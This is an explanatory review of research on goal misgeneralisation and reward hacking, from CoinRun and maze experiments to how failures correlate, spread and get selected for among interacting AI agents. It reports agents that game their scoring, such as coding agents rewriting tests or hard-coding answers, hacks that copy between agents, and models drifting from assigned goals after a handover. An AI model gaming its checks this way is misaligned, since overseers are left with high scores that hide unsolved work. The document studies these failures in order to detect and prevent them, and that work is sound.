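# What single-agent evidence on goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking implies for interacting agents

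## What are goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking, and how can agents affect one another?

Goal misgeneralisation and reward hacking can both lead an AI system that learns from reward to do something its designers did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, the designers score the system correctly during training, but it still learns to pursue the wrong goal. In reward hacking, the system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Most of the evidence on both comes from systems tested alone. Whether it carries over to systems that work together depends on what the experimenters measured and what they kept constant.

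The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the experiments below, a neural network computes the policy. The designers assign a numerical reward to each step, written R(s, a, s′) for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. Training adjusts the network's weights to push the policy towards a higher expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards with later ones discounted. The training distribution is the range of situations the agent meets during training and how often each occurs.

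Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent leaves its training distribution and keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. This differs from simple incompetence, where the agent gets stuck or acts at random. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) gave what they believed to be the first explicit experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, which they called "objective robustness failure". They say it requires training varied enough to produce real skill, and a proxy goal that roughly tracks the true reward during training but diverges from it afterwards.

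"Goal" here describes behaviour. For Koch and colleagues, an agent has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to any learning system and adds the condition that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would bring the ability out. Without this condition, a system that simply lacked the ability would count as having the wrong goal. Neither definition requires the network to contain a representation of a goal, let alone a desire.

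Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking in how the agent scores on the designers' own measure. An agent that hacks its reward scores well, as when a coding agent rewarded for passing tests rewrites the tests. (Older literature classes such cases as specification gaming.) An agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly once the situation changes, because the measure was right but the agent is pursuing something else. A designer who monitors the reward after deployment can therefore notice goal misgeneralisation, but a successful hack produces a high reward that looks like good performance.

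Real cases are not always easy to classify. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that its developers had tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps the tuning had used mostly innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it does harm" call for the same response. That would be goal misgeneralisation. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may well have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward itself was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy. Shah and colleagues do not decide between these explanations, and the model's behaviour alone could not have shown which was right.

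### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game with a correctly specified reward. Karl Cobbe and four colleagues introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well trained agents perform on levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a coin lies at the far right, beyond fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. A program generates each level from a number, so there are practically unlimited levels and memorising them does not help.

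Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always in its usual place. They then put the agent in new levels where the coin was in a random but reachable position. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes hitting the coin by accident on the way. In training, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin had earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either goal. The experimenters suspect that the agent learned to move right as far as possible because that is a very simple pattern of action.

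The size of the effect is harder to state than the videos suggest, because an agent that runs right will collect many coins without aiming for them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. An untrained baseline that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, which the researchers attributed to better avoidance of monsters and lava. In one of their examples, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it.

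Shah and colleagues reached the same conclusion by training CoinRun agents with a different algorithm and testing them with the coin invisible. The agents' average reward was nearly the same as with a visible coin, so they did not rely on seeing coins to collect them.

To test how much variety in training corrects this failure, Koch and colleagues trained agents in environments that placed the coin at random in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of cases, and counted how often each agent later missed the coin and ran to the end. Agents failed less often as the share of random placements rose. Koch (as jbkjr) and Langosco also posted the results on the forum LessWrong, in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021). One reader, adamShimi, read the chart as showing that placing the coin at random in 2% of cases cut the failure to about a third. He also noticed that deaths and stuck characters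 became more frequent, which nobody has properly explained. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of coin positions. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level later found coins anywhere in the level.

Despite such results, a little variety in training may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why. A level is "distinguishing" if pursuing the proxy goal there can lose the agent true reward, and α is the share of such levels in training. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. In practice, training stops somewhere within a margin ε of the best possible return. If α ≤ ε,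 the proxy-pursuing policy falls inside that margin and training may settle on it. If a share β of levels are distinguishing after training, and the policy loses more than C on each, it loses more than βC on average.

With the invented values α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.5, an agent within 0.01 of a perfect return in training would lose more than 0.5 in use. The theorem shows only that this can happen. The policy that training finds depends on the network and the algorithm.

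Experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that agents can learn the wrong goal even when some training levels distinguish it from the true one, and that the share of such levels needed to prevent this varies by task. They tested shares from one in 100,000 to one in ten in three maze tasks. In the first, the true goal was cheese and the proxy was the corner where the cheese usually lay. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated the two. The threshold was similar in a task that rewarded only opening chests, where the proxy was collecting keys. In the third task, the proxy was a dish that usually sat with the cheese, and 1% was enough. The paper describes the earlier CoinRun result as showing that 2% "prevents" the failure, which is a stronger claim than a fall to a third. Either way, 2% would have been too little for two of the three mazes.

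It is also unclear what goal the CoinRun agent had learned, because "run to the end" and "move right" fit its behaviour about equally well. In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues examined the agent's two components separately. The actor picks the actions, and the critic estimates how much reward lies ahead and so guides the actor's training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The experimenters then made the end wall permeable. An actor in line with its critic should have stopped at the wall, but this one went straight through all 114 times it reached it. The actor therefore kept moving right, past the wall that the critic rated highly, and neither component tracked the coin.

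This limits what one can infer from changing a single condition. Moving the coin ruled out "get the coin" as a description of the agent's goal, but another change was needed to separate two of the remaining candidates, and further changes might separate more. Looking inside the network has not established the goal either. Koch and Langosco report in their forum post that the model they examined seemed sensitive to the coin in some way they could not identify. Jacob Hilton replied that this model came from the original CoinRun while the test levels came from a slightly different later edition, so the coin's position was not the only thing that had changed.

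Another result from Armstrong and colleagues bears on how little information was missing. In their method, an agent collected images from 50 unrewarded test levels and constructed two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person then picked between them. After further training on the chosen candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% when nobody chose and it pursued the average of both. One binary choice by a person therefore added about six points. The method is proprietary, two of the five experimenters work for the company Aligned AI, and their agent had extra practice on the test levels that the standard agent did not.

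None of this evidence gives a base rate. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralisation, and that these examples are therefore weak evidence of how likely it is in practice. The same is true of CoinRun.

### What changes when there are other agents

Each of these experiments put one agent into a world that the experimenters had built and could reset. The experimenters chose what the agent would see, only the game's rules and the agent's actions changed that world, and fixed code computed the reward. Even the theory relies on this arrangement. Koch and colleagues tried to define goal-directed behaviour formally, and they concede that systems of several agents do not fit naturally into their definition. Agents can affect one another by reading each other's output, acting on the same world, and scoring, training or competing with one another.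 Each of these lets something vary that the experimenters had held fixed.

One agent can affect another through what it reads, as when a coding agent opens a file that another agent wrote, or a language model receives another model's answer as part of its instructions. Unlike in a single-agent test, these inputs depend on the other agent's failings, so an agent may read another's hack as a worked example. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had trained beside a bot which always took the correct route. When they substituted a bot that took a wrong route, the agent followed that one too and lost a lot of reward. An agent can copy a strategy, meaning a particular trick, from what it reads, but reading does not change its weights or any disposition, meaning a lasting tendency, that it has.

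An agent's actions can have different results when other agents share its environment. Shah and colleagues built a small grid in which an agent earns reward by chopping trees. The grid has room for ten trees, and new ones appear more often when more are standing. The chance of a new tree at each step approaches 0.3 when the grid is nearly full, is about 0.2 with four trees left, and is one in a million with none. Their agent, which kept learning as it acted, usually chopped down every tree before it learned to conserve them. An agent that had settled on chopping one tree every five steps could keep that up alone, on average, as long as at least four trees were standing. Two agents with this policy would together chop 0.4 trees per step, which is more than the grid can ever replace, so the trees would run out.

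Neither policy has changed, but a pace of chopping that was sustainable for one agent is not sustainable for two. An agent that had learned to watch the number of trees would slow down, while one that had learned only the pace would keep chopping at the same rate. Testing a single agent in a well-stocked grid cannot reveal which of these it has learned.

When one agent scores another, it changes the reward itself. CoinRun rewarded the agent for collecting the coin, and that rule did not depend on any agent's policy. If the evaluator is another model, the reward depends on what that model tends to accept, and the first agent can exploit any flaw in those judgements. The reward can therefore be faulty even if the designer gave the evaluator good instructions. Shah and colleagues discuss proposals for models to help evaluate other models, often copies that share weights, in the hope that the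 copy can reveal what the original "knows" about its own bad behaviour. The hope is reasonable, but a copy with the same weights will probably pass an error that the original cannot recognise. If the evaluator or an opponent is still learning, the training distribution changes as well.

That movement can be useful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose adding an adversary that makes the agent's training harder by looking for levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the return the agent got and the best return available. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is out of its corner, so the adversary presents more of those levels until ignoring the cheese no longer earns a high return. In theory, an ideal version of the scheme rules out goal misgeneralisation across every level the adversary can choose, provided that the reward is reliable there. In the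 mazes, the most flexible adversary with an exact measure of regret kept the agent pursuing the right goal even when only one in 100,000 of the original levels was distinguishing.

Measuring regret exactly is usually impractical because it requires solving each level first. The more realistic version estimated regret by treating the agent's highest return so far on a level as the best possible. In the keys-and-chests task, the agent rarely got a good return on the levels that mattered, so its estimated regret there was small. The adversary therefore favoured other levels, and the agent did worse than under ordinary training with no adversary.

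## How does a failure rate measured on one agent translate to a group?

A test of one agent usually gives a failure rate, p, the share of tasks on which the agent hacked its reward or pursued the wrong goal. If every agent in a group of n keeps the rate it had alone, the group will average np failures per round of tasks. This average is the same whether the failures happen one at a time or all at once. It no longer holds if agents copy from one another or if some agents get more of the work than others. The worked examples below use invented numbers unless a source is named.

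### Independent failures

If 50 agents each do one task with an independent 2% chance of failure, one of them fails on average (50 × 0.02). The chance that none fails is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 64%. The chance of more than five failures is about 1 in 2,000.

The jump from 2% to 64% arises because a group has more chances to fail, and it does not mean that the agents behave worse together. If a single leaked password is enough to do the damage, the 64% chance of at least one failure matters most. A team that finds and repairs each failure separately will care more about the average number of failures, which is one.

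The number of opportunities to fail matters more here than the number of agents. If M independent decisions have probabilities p₁ to p_M of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_M), which is close to the sum of the probabilities when that sum is small. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation for how often a group produces the first instance of an unsafe strategy. An agent that goes wrong once in 10,000 decisions would get through a test of 1,000 decisions without a failure about nine times in ten, but a group of such agents making 100,000 decisions would average ten failures.

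Testing for such rare failures directly would take too many trials. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead estimates how likely each test query is to bring out the behaviour, and extrapolates to far more queries than anyone could run. This extrapolation depends on deployment queries resembling the test queries.

### Correlated failures

Now suppose that the 50 agents always fail together, perhaps because they are copies of one model and fail on the same inputs. The average is still one failure per round, but 98% of rounds have no failures and 2% have 50. The standard deviation, a measure of how far rounds typically fall from the average, rises from about 1 to 7. The chance of at least one failure drops from 64% to 2%, so counting only the rounds with a failure would make this group look much safer, even though all 50 agents can fail at once, which practically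 never happens in the independent group.

Most real groups fall between these extremes. In a simple model from *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), all the agents share one outcome with probability ρ, and otherwise their outcomes are independent. The correlation between any two agents' failures is then ρ, and the variance in the number of failures among n agents is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they failed independently. With 50 agents and ρ = 0.3, that factor is 15.7 and the standard deviation is nearly 4 failures. At least one agent fails in about 45% of rounds, and all 50 fail in about one round in 170.

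Correlation also weakens the checks agents make on each other's work. Suppose three checkers each miss 2% of hacks and the majority decides. If they miss hacks independently, the majority misses 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. If all three miss the same hacks, the majority misses 2%, the same as a single checker.

Even a small overlap in failures removes much of the benefit. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, borrow a method from reliability engineering that attributes a fraction γ of the failure rate to a cause affecting every agent. For the three checkers, γ = 10% raises the majority's miss rate from 0.12% to 0.30%, and γ = 50% raises it to about 1%. The step that combines the votes can also fail. If it fails 1% of the time, the system will fail at least that often, however many checkers it has.

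*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much the errors of nine language models from seven families overlapped. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and an answer counted as an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Dividing the nine votes by the factor that inflates the variance, 1 + 8 × 0.391, shows that the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

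Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error patterns. Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the shortfall to shared difficulty (13.5% with a finer grouping of the items), even though people disagree on many of the items. More accurate judges may not help much, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

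Assuming independence can also be too pessimistic. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read official web pages and list the hazard statements for chemical substances. On substances with several statements, the best model never failed in 70 runs, while the other two failed in 7 of 69 and 30 of 70. If those two had failed independently, they would have failed together and outvoted the best model in about three runs. The majority vote failed only once. This part of the test covered only seven substances, so the result could easily have been different, but it shows that two weak agents may complement each other.

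### Failures that agents copy

So far each agent has kept its own failure rate, but if agents read each other's work, one agent's hack can raise the next agent's rate. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition under which a copied hack spreads along a chain of coding agents. Each agent reads k pieces of code that the previous agent wrote for other tasks, then writes its own. Only code that passes an automatic test moves along the chain, but some of it passes by tricking the test.

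Let x be the hacked share of the code that passed. While x is small, the chance that an agent sees exactly one hacked example is about kx, and the chance that it sees two or more is negligible. Let θ₁ be the chance that the agent produces a hack after seeing one hacked example. Hacks then make up about kθ₁x of its attempts. Let u₀ be the chance that it passes without hacking when it has seen no hacked examples. Since the next agent sees only code that passed, the new hacked share is

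x′ ≈ kθ₁x / (u₀ + kθ₁x) ≈ (kθ₁ / u₀) x.

The propagation factor is therefore R = kθ₁/u₀. A small hacked share shrinks at each step if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1. If R is exactly 1, whether the share shrinks or grows depends on the terms that the approximation leaves out.

Suppose each agent reads five examples and has a 10% chance of hacking after seeing one hack. If it solves 80% of its tasks honestly, R = 5 × 0.1 / 0.8, or about 0.63. A hacked share of 1% then falls to about 0.6% at the next step and 0.4% at the step after that. If the tasks are harder and the agent solves only 30% honestly, R is about 1.67, and the same 1% grows to about 1.7% and then 2.8%. The agent is equally likely to copy a hack it sees in both cases, but on the harder tasks it produces less honest code to dilute the hacks. Hu and colleagues estimate values of R both above and below 1.

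Calling u₀ the honest success rate is a slight simplification. u₀ counts every pass that the experimenters did not classify as a hack, and their detector covered only three mechanisms. Some agents also passed tests by writing the expected answers into the code, which the detector would miss.

The theorem also assumes that agents draw their examples independently and at random, with replacement, from the code that passed. It assumes that an agent's chances of hacking and of succeeding depend only on how many hacked examples it sees, and that these chances stay the same along the chain. Real chains can break this assumption, because agents may rewrite a hack or add a justification that makes it more persuasive to the next reader. Finally, the theorem assumes that an agent that has seen no hacked example never hacks, so a strategy that disappears does not come back.

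R also applies only while hacks are rare, because it leaves out how an agent behaves after seeing two or more. Suppose an agent hacks 10% of the time and succeeds honestly 80% of the time after seeing one or two hacked examples, but hacks 90% of the time and succeeds honestly 10% of the time after seeing three or more. With k = 5 and u₀ = 0.8, R is still about 0.63. A hacked share of 30% falls to about 24% at the next step, but a share of 60% rises to about 67%. A group could therefore recover from an occasional hack but not from a large outbreak.

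For R above 1, the theorem guarantees that the hacked share will grow up to a certain level. With k = 5, θ₁ = 0.1 and u₀ = 0.3, the share will grow by at least a fifth per step until it reaches about 2.3%. It may well keep growing after that, but that depends on how the agent responds to several hacks at once.

Chance also matters, because each agent makes a limited number of attempts. At a hacked share of 1%, the agent in this example hacks in about 0.5% of its attempts, so 100 attempts would contain no hack about 60% of the time. Under the theorem's assumptions, the strategy would die out in those cases even though R is 1.67.

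Wu and colleagues use a related quantity from epidemiology, R₀, the average number of further agent sessions that one affected session causes to adopt the unsafe strategy. In the simplest case, it is the number of sessions that receive the affected session's work multiplied by the chance that each one continues the strategy. If R₀ is below 1, one initial failure results in an average of 1/(1 − R₀) failures, including itself. With five recipients and a 10% chance for each, R₀ is 0.5 and the average total is 2. Raising the chance to 18% makes R₀ 0.9 and the average total 10. Contagion can therefore multiply failures even when every outbreak eventually stops. R₀ counts affected sessions, so honest successes do not enter into it, whereas R tracks the hacked share of accepted work.

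### Failures that selection favours

A group's failure rate can also rise without any agent copying another or changing its behaviour. This can happen when agents with higher scores get more work, or when developers keep and duplicate those agents. If the scoring is flawed, this selection favours agents that exploit the flaw.

The replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory, describes how the shares of competing types change when each grows in proportion to its success. Let x be the hacking variant's share of the work, s_h its score and s_o the score of the ordinary agents. If the next round's work goes to each type in proportion to its current share times its score, then

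x′ = x s_h / (x s_h + (1 − x) s_o).

The ratio of hacking to ordinary agents, x/(1 − x), is therefore multiplied by s_h/s_o in every round. Suppose ordinary agents pass the test on 60% of tasks and solve all of those, while the hacking variant passes on 95% but actually solves only 30%. If the hacking variant starts with 1% of the work, the group changes as follows.

| Round | Hacking variant's share | Tasks passed | Tasks really solved |
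|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 9% | 63% | 57% |
| 10 | 50% | 78% | 45% |
| 20 | 99% | 95% | 30% |

Anyone watching only the pass rate would see steady improvement. Retesting the agents individually would not reveal the cause, because each would perform as before.

The model requires an existing hacking variant, since a share of zero stays at zero. Selection cannot act on fifty identical copies of one agent, although they are the group most exposed to correlated failure. Producing more variants can make things worse. In a model from *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), an agent generates variants of itself and an evaluator with the wrong target picks among them, so more variants only bring the agent to the wrong target faster. The population can still recover if survival also depends on actual reproductive success, which is independent of the evaluator.

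The example assumes that hacking benefits an agent, which may not hold if the evaluator catches enough of it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a reason it often could: variants that only appear safe during evaluation avoid the performance loss that comes with being safe. There is also some direct evidence that agents get more work when flawed scores favour them. Several of the models that Hu and colleagues used to assign coding tasks chose a hacking agent more often than a non-hacking version of the same agent.

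Scores may also depend on which other agents are present. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) paired three types of agent built on Kimi-K2 and measured the average payoff of each type against each other type. Testing each type alone could not have supplied these payoffs, which the paper then put into the replicator equation.

### What a test of one agent can supply

An ordinary single-agent test can measure p and u₀ if it has enough trials and its tasks resemble those the group will face. Measuring u₀ also requires a stricter check than the one the agent can trick, because otherwise hacks will count as successes.

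An average failure rate does not measure the correlation between agents' failures. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 1,000 tasks. It may have a 2% chance of failing on every task, in which case copies working on the same task fail independently. Or it may always fail on those 20 tasks and never on the others, in which case the copies fail together. Distinguishing these cases requires running each task more than once. If p_i is the failure rate on task i and p is the average failure rate, the correlation between two copies given the same randomly chosen task is the variance of p_i across tasks divided by p(1 − p). In the chemical test, Tunctürk and colleagues ran each model ten times per substance, and all seven failures of the second-best model came from a single substance.

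Repeated runs still don't capture the effects of anything the agents share only in deployment, such as a misleading file they all read. If the agents are different models, the experimenter also has to compare their errors on the same tasks, as Kohli did.

Measuring θ₁ takes only one agent, but that agent must read a hacked example, which tests of an agent working alone don't include. A low p is a poor guide to θ₁. Wu and colleagues gave four models 20 ordinary tasks each, and the models took a prohibited action in 0 to 5% of them. When the models resumed work from a history in which another agent was about to take such an action, the rate was 40 to 95%. This experiment tested a single handoff with an invented history, so it does not show how often prohibited actions would start to spread between agents or how far they would spread. Wu and colleagues say that estimating contact and recovery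 rates requires experiments on whole groups.

The example must also appear in a setting like the one the agent will work in. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Measurements of one agent predicted how far posts spread, but only if they factored in how many accounts each agent followed. An agent shared a post at most 1% of the time when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had shared it, but 20 to 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. If coding agents respond similarly to group size, a value of θ₁ measured with five examples will not hold for ten, and doubling k need not double R.

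Testing an agent can't measure the strength of selection, because that depends on what people or other programs do with the scores. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) defines selection pressure as how much a model's performance counts in deciding whether to use it for the next generation. Modellers often have to choose a value. For instance, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users choosing AI assistants and sets the selection parameter, β, to 1, which makes users more likely, but not certain, to imitate successful choices.

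How strongly scores affect the allocation of work can matter more than the agent's own hacking rate. Suppose each agent in the table gets work each round in proportion to its current share times e^(βs), where s is its score. With β = 1, the hacking variant goes from 1% to more than half of the work in 14 rounds. With β = 0.1, this takes 132 rounds, and with β = 0, its share never changes.

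## What happens to a learned proxy goal when other agents are present?

In CoinRun, the agent learned a proxy goal about the layout of the level. An agent that trains alongside a reliable partner can learn a proxy goal about the partner, such as going wherever the partner goes, and its performance then depends on whom it follows.

### Learning to follow a partner

The best-documented case was first reported as a success in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022), which trained an agent to pick up knowledge by watching others. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape containing at least four coloured spheres, which it must visit in a repeating order that it isn't given. The first sphere it enters always earns +1. After that, each correct sphere earns +1 and each wrong one −1. One order and its reverse both count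 as correct, so with n spheres a random guess at the order is right with probability 2/(n − 1)!, or one in twelve for five spheres.

During training, a scripted expert that knew the order moved through the same landscape. It disappeared at random during an episode, so the agent had to remember the route. The agent received no reward for following the expert, but an extra objective trained its network to predict where the expert was. Agents that trained without the expert or without this objective could not solve even part of the task.

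The trained agent copied the expert very faithfully. In each of 1,000 trials, the expert demonstrated one of the two correct directions, and the agent went the same way in every cycle it completed. Both directions earned the same reward, so the agent must have been using the expert's example.

Shah and colleagues then tested this agent in landscapes with five spheres, running 100 random seeds with each of three bots: the expert, a bot that acted at random, and an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed the anti-expert and scored far worse than a random policy, which usually gets 0 or 1. Under the reward rule, following the anti-expert through ten spheres earns 1 − 9 = −8, compared with 10 for following the expert. The agent's inputs included its past reward, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

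Bhoopchand and colleagues had seen the same weakness. When a bot demonstrated a wrong route and then disappeared, their agent kept repeating that route on its own. They found this unsurprising because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts.

In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe the learned goal as "follow the red agent", after the expert's colour in their videos. In training, following the expert earned almost the same reward as visiting the spheres in the right order. An agent trained alone could not learn this proxy, because it would have no other agent to follow. The proxy also works only while the partner is competent and has a compatible goal, and the agent's designers may not control either condition.

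The agent still found its way around obstacles when it was with the anti-expert, so it had not simply lost its skills. It did lose competence when Shah and colleagues flipped its view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. It is less clear that the agent beside the anti-expert could still achieve the intended goal, as their definition requires. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that this agent could not solve the task with no bot present, so it may not have been able to find the right order by itself. But it could have avoided nearly all the penalties by standing still.

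The forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, by the same team, describes this failure as found "in the wild", without anyone trying to cause it. Ed Hughes, who helped develop the agent, had pointed it out to the team. It is therefore better evidence than CoinRun that such proxies arise on their own, although one case doesn't show how often they do.

### Opponents and strangers

For any one agent, the other agents are part of the environment. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the chance of reaching state s′ when the agent takes action a and its partner takes action b. If the partner chooses b with probability π(b | s), the agent faces

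P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b).

A new partner changes π, and therefore P, even if the rules in T stay the same. Pairing an agent with a new partner is a distribution shift, as moving the coin was. Many of the resulting failures are failures of competence.

*Adversarial Policies* (2019) gave an early demonstration with simulated robots in two-player contact games. The victims had trained by self-play, learning against randomly chosen older versions of opponents that were also learning, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. The experimenters then froze each victim and trained a new opponent only to beat it. Some of these adversaries won without playing the game in any recognisable way. In one game, the adversary was supposed to block a runner, but it lay on the ground in an odd posture and the runner fell over. The runner did better when it could not see the adversary's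 position, so seeing the adversary was causing it to fail.

A robot that falls over has lost its competence and is not pursuing some other goal. The same is largely true of KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Researchers trained adversaries that do not play Go well but beat KataGo by leading it to misjudge large encircled groups of stones. KataGo was still playing to win, but it had a gap in its skill that ordinary opponents had not exposed.

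Agents can also do badly with partners that are trying to cooperate. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll et al. (2019) used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves. When paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. The better agents gained mostly by adapting to the human's way of playing, which self-play had given the others little reason to learn.

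A later result, from *OvercookedV2* (2025), is harder to classify. Self-play agents developed private conventions, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal. When paired with strangers, some stalled completely, which is lost competence. Others kept delivering the wrong recipe, which looks more like a changed goal. Perhaps those agents had learned to cook whatever the counter indicated, and the stranger had put an ingredient there for another reason. Researchers could help settle this by placing ingredients on the counter and checking whether the agent's recipe changed.

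### Goal drift in language-model agents

Few experiments seem to have tested goal misgeneralisation in language-model agents that work with other agents. The closest evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns goal drift, which *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) defines as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective.

In their main experiment, a model managed the investments of a fictional hedge fund. It was told to maximise profit, while messages and news put pressure on it to cut emissions instead. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept pursuing profit over 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. The experimenters then had the other models continue for ten steps from the history of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal when run alone, generally moved further from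 it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Some models that would have passed a test alone therefore failed after a handover, much as in the handoff experiment by Wu and colleagues.

The drift score makes it difficult to separate a changed goal from poor execution. It is

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/B,

where A is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that work against it, and B is the total budget. Suppose a model inherits 10 units in the wrong stocks and receives one new unit in each of ten steps. If it invests all the new money correctly but sells nothing, A and M are both 10 and the score is 0.5, even though every purchase it made served the right goal.

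Several models did something similar in a variant where GPT-4o-mini had to minimise emissions for a while and then return to pursuing profit. After taking over, they bought profitable stocks with new money but kept the green stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the models to use the whole budget. The models could also have identified the goal correctly but failed to carry it out. The main experiment is better evidence of a changed goal, because Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made trades in it that raised the score.

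However, the other agent may not have mattered much. In a further test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the experimenters changed its instructions to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, even though no other agent had contributed to the history. These models may continue any pattern in their context, regardless of who produced it. If so, a weaker partner would do harm by supplying a worse history than the model would have produced itself.

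The setting also mattered. In a simulated emergency room, the models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while the messages pressed them to go by medical need. After a handover under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The experiments used five to ten runs per condition, and the newest models date from late 2025. No two agents acted at the same time, and the experiments did not trace the drift to a proxy goal learned in training.

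Dividing a task among agents can produce another kind of drift. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent in a team as drifting when it puts its own role's objective above the team's task. For example, an agent assigned to find evidence might keep searching after the team has enough to answer the question. This proxy exists only because there is a team, but the agent did not have to misgeneralise to acquire it, because the designers wrote it into the agent's role.

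Research on goal misgeneralisation has grown in scale, but it has not focused on the effect of other agents. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in over 100 different ways and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments to see whether an agent's training predicts the goal it will pursue. An equivalent experiment on the effect of other agents would keep the training fixed and vary the partners, but no study of comparable size seems to have done this.

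### Does training with many partners help?

Varying the coin's position in training taught CoinRun agents to look for the coin. The obvious equivalent for a social proxy is to vary the partners. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training their agent with noisy experts and with experts whose objectives differ from its own, so that it learns whom to copy. This remedy is plausible, and Shah and colleagues mention it too, but they tested varied training on CoinRun and not on this agent, so these experiments do not show that varying the partners works.

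The original training already varied the landscape size, terrain, obstacles, expert speed and rate at which the expert disappeared, and it widened these ranges as the agent improved. But the expert never deliberately led the agent the wrong way, so the share of distinguishing levels, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call α, was close to zero despite this variation.

Training in more varied landscapes may have preserved the proxy goal of following the expert. When Bhoopchand and colleagues trained an agent only in small, flat landscapes with four spheres, it learned first to follow the expert, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the order of the spheres by trial and error, without the expert. An agent trained in landscapes that grew as it improved never reached that last stage. An agent that can find the order for itself could presumably recover from a bad partner, so the extra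 variety may have removed a safeguard against following one.

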